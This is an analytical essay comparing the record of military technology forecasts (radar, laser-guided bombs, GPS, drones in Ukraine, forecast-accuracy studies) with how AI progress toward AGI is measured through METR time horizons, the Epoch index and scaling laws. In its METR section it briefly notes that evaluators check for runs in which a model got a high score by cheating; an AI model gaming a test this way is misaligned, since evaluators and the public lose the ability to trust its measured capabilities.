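Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of research, would not release £10,000 without a demonstration. On February 26, Watson-Watt and Wilkins used signals from a BBC transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away.

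By the summer of 1940 Dowding, who commanded Britain's fighters, had connected a chain of coastal radar stations by telephone to plotting rooms, where staff checked each report against the others and controllers directed pilots toward the raid. This let him keep his fighters on the ground until he needed them, so a small force could meet most of the large German attacks. In December 1941 the United States had good radar in Hawaii but no working organization like Dowding's. Radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor from more than 130 miles away, but the officer they telephoned assumed that the aircraft were American bombers and told them not to worry.

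### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The Thanh Hoa bridge carried a railroad and a road over the Ma River, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, on one of North Vietnam's main supply routes. It was 540 feet long and only 56 feet wide. American aircraft attacked it on April 3, 1965, with 750-pound bombs and the Bullpup, a missile that the pilot steered by radio while watching a flare on its tail. The Bullpups that hit the bridge did almost no damage. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7* quotes an Air Force historian who compared them to "B-B pellets" fired at a Sherman tank.

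A year later the Air Force tried a pancake-shaped explosive that its engineers had built, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Breaking the Dragon's Jaw* (2011). It weighed 5,000 pounds and was eight feet across, and a transport aircraft would drop it into the river so that it floated down to the bridge and exploded underneath. The first crew dropped five of these weapons, but the bridge survived, and the second crew did not return. The Navy then attacked with the Walleye, a television-guided bomb, also without significant effect, until President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968. By then all three new weapons tried against the bridge had failed, including two that were guided.

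Unlike the Bullpup, a laser-guided bomb steers itself. One crew member keeps a laser pointed at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light and moves the fins to steer toward it. Engineers first tested such bombs in 1965 and American crews tried them in combat in 1968, but the bombing halt delayed their use at Thanh Hoa until 1972.

Air University, the Air Force's school for officers, counts 873 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the bridge and at least 11 aircraft lost before the laser-guided attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives almost the same totals, 871 and 11, for the whole seven years. On April 27, 1972, twelve F-4 fighters, eight carrying laser-guided bombs, knocked the bridge off its western support, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972*. On May 13, another 14 aircraft put it out of action. The Air Force lost no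 aircraft in the two raids, which took 26 sorties.

| | Before laser-guided bombs | April and May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 873 | 26 |
| Aircraft lost | 11 | 0 |
| Result | Bridge damaged but still in use | Bridge out of action |

The earlier attacks therefore used about 34 times as many sorties (873 ÷ 26) and still failed. The difference in losses is weaker evidence that each flight became safer, because at the old rate of one aircraft per 79 sorties, the Americans would have expected to lose only a third of an aircraft in 26 sorties. They saved lives mainly by flying far fewer sorties.

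The table's comparison is imperfect. The figure for 1972 may leave out escorts, whereas the 79 aircraft in the first raid of 1965 included escorts and tankers. The laser-guided bombs in the May raid also weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, about three to four times as much as the bombs of 1965. Weight may have mattered a great deal, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 300 of the lighter bombs hit the bridge on the second day without bringing it down, though the Vietnam War Commemoration says that few weapons hit. Guidance would have helped in either case, since it let crews put several heavy bombs in the same spot. Even if escorts tripled the total for 1972, the earlier campaign would still have used 11 times as many sorties.

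Thanh Hoa was also an unusually hard target. American aircraft destroyed 25 other North Vietnamese bridges with older weapons by the end of May 1965, so the average gain from laser guidance must have been smaller than the gain at Thanh Hoa. The North Vietnamese started repairing the bridge at once, and in October 1972 Navy aircraft had to return to break it in half, using an improved Walleye and ordinary bombs. *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history from the U.S. Department of Defense, credits laser-guided bombs with making "true precision a reality" by the end of the war, but adds that darkness and bad weather were still problems. The bombs hit targets as their designers had promised, but nobody had designed them to settle the war, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

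### GPS and the 1977 audit

The Pentagon planned GPS, then called NAVSTAR, as a system of 24 satellites that would let aircraft, ships and soldiers find their position to within about 10 meters, at any hour and in any weather. It expected to finish by 1987 at a cost of $1.2 billion, not counting the receivers. The Air Force declared the system fully operational in 1995, eight years late.

Lin cites the government's 1977 audit, *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan* (Staats, 1977), as an example of early skepticism about GPS, but Staats criticized the Pentagon's procedure and did not predict that the satellites would fail or prove useless. He was checking whether the Pentagon had followed new rules for buying weapons, which required officials to define a need first and then compare several ways of meeting it. The Navy and Air Force had assumed from the beginning that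 they needed a satellite. A senior Pentagon research official had complained that the accuracy requirements seemed to come from the Air Force's proposed system rather than from what its forces needed. Still, Staats wrote that NAVSTAR would meet the need for worldwide navigation.

According to the audit, the Air Force's space office said its early work was meant to establish "a solid advocacy base" for getting the system approved. Lin blames this behavior for overselling, yet the system became one of the most useful military technologies of the century. Likewise, evidence that AI companies promote their products for money does not show that the products will fail.

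The first GPS satellites were launched in 1978. The large military effect came in 1991, before the system was complete. Wirtz recounts that GPS let American armored divisions cross a desert without landmarks and surprise Iraq's Republican Guard.

### Drones in Ukraine

Cheap drones are the least settled case of the five. Wirtz cites General Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt. They wrote in 2024 that a simple attack drone can cost $500, that ten of them, or $5,000 worth, can immobilize a $10 million Russian tank, and that drones had accounted for two thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. Schmidt has an interest in the matter because he has backed a company that makes drones for Ukraine.

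Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London, who don't have that interest, reported something similar in February 2025. They estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment, and found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's attack drones never reached their targets. The drones are cheap enough to cause that much damage even though most of them fail. If 70 percent fail, each hit costs about $1,700.

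Drones' share of the damage is hard to measure. Jakub Jajcay, who flew attack drones in Ukraine, wrote that most of his unit's flights attacked targets that other weapons had already hit, so a drone may get the credit for a tank that a mine had stopped. Wirtz notes that drones work better alongside artillery, which disrupts jamming and forces infantry to take cover. Lin adds that Ukrainian units often use inexpensive drones to direct artillery fire, and that critics credit much of Ukraine's success to Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators.

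Others see attrition and stalemate in the slow-moving front. Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine resembled earlier wars more than a new kind of war. Tank losses in the first year were heavy, but the major armies of the Second World War had lost comparable shares of their tanks, and deep, well-manned defenses had been stopping attacks since 1917. Biddle wrote before either side had very large numbers of attack drones, so his evidence is stronger against the claims made in 2022 than against those made now.

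The RMA's advocates promised quick victories, and a stalemate is evidence against that promise. But new weapons can change warfare and still produce a stalemate, as machine guns and artillery did in 1914. Ukraine has also made the kind of organizational change that Krepinevich's definition of a revolution requires, by creating a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024.

Wirtz thinks drones continue the revolution of the 1990s but that it is too early to judge how well they would work against a fully capable opponent. He can imagine a force with better sensors, jammers and drone-killing drones breaking through before the defender's drones had much effect. He also recalls a prediction by Colin Gray, the critic of the RMA, that information technology would spread quickly because so much of it came from commercial companies. This happened in Ukraine, where both armies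 have drones and neither has gained a lasting advantage from them.

On this evidence, drones have belatedly fulfilled the RMA's forecast about sensors and precision but contradicted its forecast of short wars won by small forces. This matters for AGI too, because drones have so far transformed warfare without giving either side a decisive advantage.

### Krepinevich's list of revolutions

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The first three were the rise of infantry, artillery, and sailing warships with heavy guns. Then came new fortresses, gunpowder armies, Napoleon's mass armies, railroads and rifles, and steel warships. The last two were the tanks and aircraft carriers developed between the world wars, and nuclear weapons.

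Early military technologies changed warfare slowly. Roger Bacon had a recipe for gunpowder in 1267, and cannons appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later. But until the 1420s, besieged cities usually surrendered because they ran out of food. Then longer barrels, cheaper iron and better powder let artillery break down their defenses. A skeptic about cannons would have been right for most of a century. By contrast, Krepinevich estimates that the whole transition to nuclear weapons and missiles took about fifteen years.

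Krepinevich lists ten revolutions in about 650 years, or one every 65 years. Five of the ten fall between the 1790s and 1945, or about one every 30 years. Neither rate shows how likely an announced revolution is to be real, because the list includes only revolutions that happened.

Krepinevich also drew up the list afterward, when he could see which changes had mattered and where to divide one from the next. *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected to the word "revolution" because it "implies a suddenness that isn't there". Krepinevich had anticipated this objection. He compared a military revolution to water freezing. The temperature falls gradually, but the change comes at a definite point, when armies recognize that their old methods no longer work. Unlike the freezing point of water, though, the equivalent point for an army is not known beforehand,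 which weakens the comparison.

Krepinevich applied his definition to a case that was still being debated. Many people thought the Gulf War had proved that a revolution had taken place. In the last part of his essay for The National Interest, he answered that American forces had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in 1991, and had adopted no major new organizations since. Precision bombing therefore had a large effect almost twenty years before most of the public noticed it.

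### What separated the successes from the failures

All five technologies worked in a demonstration before they mattered in war, but several technologies that failed had also worked in demonstrations. The airborne laser shot down a missile in a test in 2010, and SDI's interceptor hit a dummy warhead in 1984. The better tests covered more of the real task. The New Mexico test used a complete bomb of the type later dropped on Nagasaki, and crews tried laser-guided bombs against real targets in 1968. The airborne laser's test left out the enemy air defenses that the aircraft would have had to survive. If test results are public, outsiders can check in advance how much of the real task a test covered. Frontier AI models have demonstrated many separate skills on real work, but there is no general agreement that any developer has demonstrated AGI.

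Whether physics permits a technology is the easiest thing to check early. Wilkins showed with a few pages of arithmetic that radar was feasible and the death ray was not. The American Physical Society's panel similarly showed how far SDI's lasers were from being usable weapons. Such checks are better at ruling technologies out than at predicting success, since physics also allowed the rail gun. The human brain proves that physics permits general intelligence, but nobody can calculate from it how much computing power a machine would need for it or when engineers will build such a machine.

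Some targets, such as bridges and cities, cannot adapt because they cannot move. Enemies can interfere with GPS, however. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of one GPS-guided artillery shell in Ukraine from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. Drones also face constant jamming, but they have remained useful because their makers adapt just as cheaply, for example by steering them through a fiber-optic cable that nobody can jam. The relative cost of adapting therefore matters more than whether the target can adapt at all, which was also Nitze's point about missile defense. Planners can identify fixed targets in advance, but they often fail to foresee countermeasures. Military AI does best where nothing is trying to deceive it, but it can fail even there. Lin describes a recognition system for a robotic tank that marked a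 tree the same way it had just marked a person.

Changes in organization are the hardest to predict. Krepinevich points out that Britain led the world in both tanks and naval aviation after the First World War and quickly lost both leads. The United States and Japan made better use of aircraft carriers, partly because each was preparing for war with the other, while Britain had to prepare for three different kinds of naval war. An observer in 1920 who knew everything about the technology would probably have picked the wrong navy as the future leader. The Pentagon has so far spent little on letting units work out new methods for using AI. Lin estimates that all innovation driven by local units, including work unrelated to AI, gets less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $384 billion budget for research and procurement in 2026.

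## How often forecasts of military technology came true

Checking every forecast in a collection shows how often those forecasts failed, which hand-picked failures and successes can't show. A few researchers have done this, and the success rates they found range from 14 to 76 percent.

### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The highest figure comes from the study closest to this subject. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined whether writers in the 1990s had correctly predicted the military equipment of 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director.

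They kept five sources: a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer; a magazine article; a think-tank report; the findings of an Army study group; and a book by Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution. They drew 81 statements from these sources, most of them about ground warfare. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, from a basic principle at level 1 to a system proven in operations at level 9. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a system had reached level 8 by 2020, meaning that developers had built it and qualified it in tests. A product from any technologically developed country also counted if it was on commercial sale or in experimental use. They did not require level 9 because a weapon's use in combat depends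 on whether a war breaks out.

Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They could skip subjects they didn't know, so between four and ten people assessed each statement. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing score instead of an average, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best.

The mean score was 0.76, but it varied a great deal by type of technology.

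| Type of technology | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

The information technologies in the first three rows averaged 0.87 over 38 statements. The physical technologies in the other four averaged 0.65 over 43.

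To see whether chance could explain this gap, Kott and Perconti counted every score of 0.5 or more as a success. That gave 36 successes out of 38 for information technologies (95 percent) and 30 out of 43 for physical ones (70 percent). A chi-squared test gave P = 0.0044, meaning that if both kinds of technology were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance fewer than five times in a thousand. When they counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, P rose to 0.035, which is weaker evidence but still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

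The test assumes that the forecasts are independent, but many are not. Several of the information forecasts describe versions of the same network of drones and ground sensors, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, the P values make the gap look more certain than it is.

### What the score leaves out

A readiness level shows that a device exists but doesn't measure its effect on war. One of the 81 statements predicted that a commander could see every enemy platform on a screen and click on any of them for details. Engineers could build and qualify such a display even if the sensors feeding it missed half the enemy, as sensors did in the Shah-i-Kot valley.

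Kott and Perconti also dropped claims that were too vague to check, such as a "growing role of information", and left out Krepinevich's 1992 assessment because it gave no date. These exclusions were hard to avoid, but the RMA rested on claims of this kind, so the score of 0.76 for devices can't be used to defend it.

The sample is also an unfair test of hype because it includes forecasts by a skeptic. O'Hanlon's book, which contributed to 33 of the 81 statements, argued against the idea that a military revolution was under way. He predicted, for example, that armies would have no electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft, while Peters predicted one on an aerial gunship. A correct prediction that a technology would not arrive raises the mean as much as a correct prediction that it would, so 0.76 is not the share of promised technologies that arrived.

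Some forecasts were also easy. Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts, but American drones were already scouting in the Gulf War that year.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, and they consider such a miss as serious as a false alarm. They are less critical of their choice of assessors, all of whom worked for the Army. These scientists knew the technology well, but they had some interest in finding that long-range forecasts are a good guide to research spending. The study's most generous measure is nearly circular, because it credits 72 of the 81 forecasts (89 percent) with pointing to promising areas where research is still active, and the Army's own spending helps keep those areas active.

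### O'Hanlon grades himself

O'Hanlon also revisited his book in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). In the 1990s, advocates of the revolution in military affairs often cited Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, and many argued that rockets, ground vehicles and other technologies were beginning to improve at a similar pace. To test this, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 areas and asked what physics and laboratory work at the time would allow by 2020. Some people claimed, for instance, that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, but neither light nor radio waves penetrate more than 100 to 200 meters of water.

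He used three ratings. "Moderate" meant an improvement of at most a few tens of percent, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent. "Revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. He rated only computer hardware and computer software revolutionary, eight areas high and the other 19 moderate.

In 2018 he kept 19 of the 29 ratings and suggested a grade of A-minus. The biggest change was to robotics, which he raised from high to revolutionary. He had looked at technologies one at a time and had not foreseen how much small, cheap computers would improve drones, or how much pressure the military would face to use drones in the wars after 2001.

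An A-minus is generous for O'Hanlon's forecasts, because he later changed all eight of his "high" ratings, lowering seven and raising one. By his revised ratings, 24 of the 29 areas made only moderate progress. Someone who in 2000 had predicted moderate progress in every area would have been right 24 times, five more than O'Hanlon, but would have missed both computers and drones. A skeptic can therefore be right about most technologies and still be wrong about the few that matter most.

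The count omits O'Hanlon's other large miss, cyber vulnerability, because it was not one of his 29 areas. Militaries put computers into nearly everything without thinking much about hackers. In 2017 a Pentagon advisory board judged that almost no major American weapon had computer systems that anyone could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period.

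His results support the RMA's critics, since engines, armor and explosives did not improve as fast as computers. They give less support to doubts that AGI will arrive, because AI is software, one of the two areas where he expected a revolution and thinks there was one. They better support doubts about AGI's military effect, because that effect would depend partly on ships, missiles and factories.

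### Why the success rates differ

Older studies found lower rates. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate the accuracy of the forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45 percent counted as accurate based on their average rating. The figure was about 80 percent for computers and communications but below about 50 percent for every other field, including defense. The forecast of inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense was among the four rated worst.

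Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about 90 to 95 percent to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He acknowledges that the passage is ambiguous.

Albright suggests that forecasts about computers did well because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. The economist John Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more progress than occurred, and underestimated only electronics.

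The lowest success rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). According to Kott and Perconti, it found that forecasts up to ten years ahead came true 38 to 39 percent of the time, and those 11 or more years ahead only 14 percent. The research grew out of work for the Pentagon, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

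Fye and colleagues used a much stricter rule. The event had to happen within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. In 1977, the Pentagon expected to finish GPS within ten years, so the margin would be three years either way. GPS was eight years late, so the forecast fails under this rule.

A forecast can also count as a miss if the technology arrives too early. One of the sources that Kott and Perconti used predicted in 1996 that drones would deliver weapons by 2020, but American drones were already firing missiles in Afghanistan in 2001. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss because it came true 19 years early.

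| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | A working system exists by 2020 | 76 percent (mean score) |
| O'Hanlon | 29 from 2000, for 2020 | He would give the same rating again | 66 percent |
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Judges call it a good prediction that came true | About 45 percent |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events 11 or more years ahead | The event happens near the predicted year | 14 percent |

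The 14 percent figure mainly measures timing, so it doesn't prove that most promised technologies never arrive. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, which is a good reason to distrust any exact date for AGI, including a distant one.

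None of these figures is a dependable base rate. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser complains that forecasters in such studies rarely stated how confident they were, and that nobody recorded what an uninformed guesser would have said at the time. Without that comparison, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, a follow-up Muehlhauser commissioned from the researchers behind the Fye study, extracted 769 long-term forecasts from 17 documents, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too.

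The military effect claim is even harder to match with a success rate, because all four studies mostly scored technologies, not their consequences. The best evidence on consequences is old and mostly civilian. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If this also holds for weapons, a forecast that AGI will transform war deserves less confidence than a forecast that AGI will exist. But Wise also found that predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change.

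### Forecasts about AI

Most early forecasts about AI were too optimistic. Herbert Simon's prediction about chess, for example, came true 30 years late. Others were impossible to grade, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Forecasts of AGI that don't define the term have the same problem.

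A forecaster's record can depend on who grades it. The futurist Andy Hines reports that Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, claimed that 78 percent of his forecasts were exactly right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. Kurzweil and Luu may have graded different forecasts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Recent AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027. When the group later compared the scenario with what had happened, it found that progress had been slower than forecast.

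These findings are compatible, because cautious experts can underestimate progress while bold ones overestimate it. They do count against lowering every AI forecast to correct for hype, since that would have made the institute's median expert even more wrong. The error in *AI 2027* also concerns the pace of progress. If progress runs at two thirds of the predicted speed, something forecast for three years from now arrives in four and a half. A defense ministry would have more time to prepare, but not much more.

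Both groups assessed progress toward AGI, not its arrival or its use in war. An expert who underestimates next year's test scores could still be right that AGI is decades away if the tests don't measure something AGI needs.

### From a success rate to a probability

A forecaster can convert the base rate of a reference class into odds. To account for new evidence, the forecaster can then multiply those odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

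Suppose, for illustration, that one person chooses a class in which one in five claims came true. The starting odds are 1 to 4. If the evidence is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 4, or a probability of 50 percent. A second person chooses a class in which one in three claims came true, so the starting odds are 1 to 2, and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 2, or 67 percent. The 17-point difference comes entirely from the choice of class, since both people agree about the evidence.

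Stronger evidence brings them closer together.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Starting from 1 to 4 | Starting from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20 percent | 33 percent |
| 4 times | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 20 times | 83 percent | 91 percent |
| 100 times | 96 percent | 98 percent |

In this example, the choice of reference class doubles the starting odds, so evidence twice as strong makes up for the difference. The published success rates are much farther apart. Someone who started from the 14 percent success rate reported by Fye and colleagues would need evidence about 19 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false just to reach the 76 percent reported by Kott and Perconti. Closing the widest gap between classes that Freitas Groff found, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, would take evidence about 2,000 times more likely if the claim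 is true.

Several findings can combine into strong evidence. If three independent findings are each four times as likely when a claim is true, together they are 64 times as likely (4 × 4 × 4). The multiplication works only if the findings are independent, which two high scores by the same AI model on similar tests are not. Evidence can also count against a claim, as the physicists' measurements did for SDI's lasers. A program that will miss its deadline is far more likely to have a laser 10,000 times too weak than one that will meet it, so the choice of reference class hardly matters.

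Forecasters can gather more evidence about the arrival of AGI as new models appear. They have much less evidence about its military effect because no army has fought with or against AGI, so their forecasts of that effect still depend heavily on which past cases they choose.

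## Whether AI progress is better measured than past defense promises

Strong evidence about AI can matter more than which past technologies it is compared with, and AI developers and outside testers publish far more evidence than the sponsors of earlier defense programs did. A skeptical physicist in 1983 had no way to test Teller's X-ray laser, but anyone can open an account and try a released AI model.

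Outsiders can also correct a developer quickly. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model and announced that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score it considered comparable with other models' scores was only 62.7 percent. By contrast, it took Congress's auditors until 1994 to establish how the Army had prepared its 1984 interceptor test.

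### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure, called the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The human's time is a measure of the task's difficulty, not of how long the model works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

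METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then runs the model six times on each task, scores the results automatically and checks for runs in which the model got a high score by cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of task length. The curve has this form:

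chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ˢ)

The exponent s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
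| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the *Time Horizon 1.1* update by METR (2026), and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Two of them are enough to work out a doubling time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and

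320 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.3 ≈ 2^2.4

so the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once in a little under four months. METR's own fit to all the leading models since 2024 gave 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole series since 2019.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, and at least one outsider has redone the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 may therefore be an artifact of the scale. But for longer tasks, Fithian found that difficulty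 rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the scale can't explain the growth from one hour to sixteen.

### The Epoch index and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, combines many tests into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which allows comparisons between models evaluated on different tests. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

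Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rate from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is about 19 points a year, but measuring up to a new record usually exaggerates the trend.

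The index and the time horizons agree closely. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the rule comes from METR's own sample of models.

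Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark also from Epoch. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Nothing in the earlier defense programs improved this much in 14 months on tests run by an outside group.

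### What scaling laws predict

Developers also have a formula for one part of AI progress. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and the error in those predictions falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the relation like this:

error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

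N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Making the model ten times larger cuts the second term by slightly more than half, and using ten times more text cuts the third by slightly less than half. Together, these steps roughly halve the avoidable error but take about a hundred times as much computing power, so each halving requires far more computing power than the last.

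These scaling laws let a developer estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. SDI's managers had no such way to predict how well their lasers would work. OpenAI has proposed tracking progress by its models' perplexity, a measure calculated from this error (thezvi, in *AI #197*). But developers can't tell from a model's error at predicting text which abilities it will have. No known value of the error corresponds to AGI, so scaling laws can't predict when AGI will arrive. They also leave out a large source of recent progress, which is further training that rewards models for correct answers in mathematics and coding.

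### How the scores can mislead

Even good tests become less informative as models improve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring of 2026, because fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the suite had too few long tasks that the best models might fail. FrontierMath's top tier has the same problem now that models solve nearly all of it.

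Changing the tasks also changes the result. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 137 minutes. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, it raised the estimate to 214 minutes, an increase of 56 percent. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error METR had already published, so anyone who had read those margins was not misled, but people who quote a horizon to the minute usually leave them out.

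A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its input, manages its memory and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The higher score is legitimate, since customers can use such features too, but only the lower one can be fairly compared with the best scores of March (0.5 percent) and July (30.2 percent). Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. On ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another (UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*).

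Some tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, requires models to fix real bugs in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set of 500) had faulty checks that rejected correct answers (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The faulty checks make models look worse than they are and the prior training makes them look better, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

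Tests other than SWE-bench Verified also had errors. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems and published the corrected set in June 2026. When it reviewed eight other tests that autumn, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the remaining four (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Such errors would be more damaging if the developers and testers had hidden them, but OpenAI and Epoch published these themselves. The Air Force never published a reliable correction of its truck counts in Laos.

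### The evidence that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders have little access to AI systems beyond the released models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up its own development. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the acceleration continues, AGI could arrive sooner than a steady trend would suggest.

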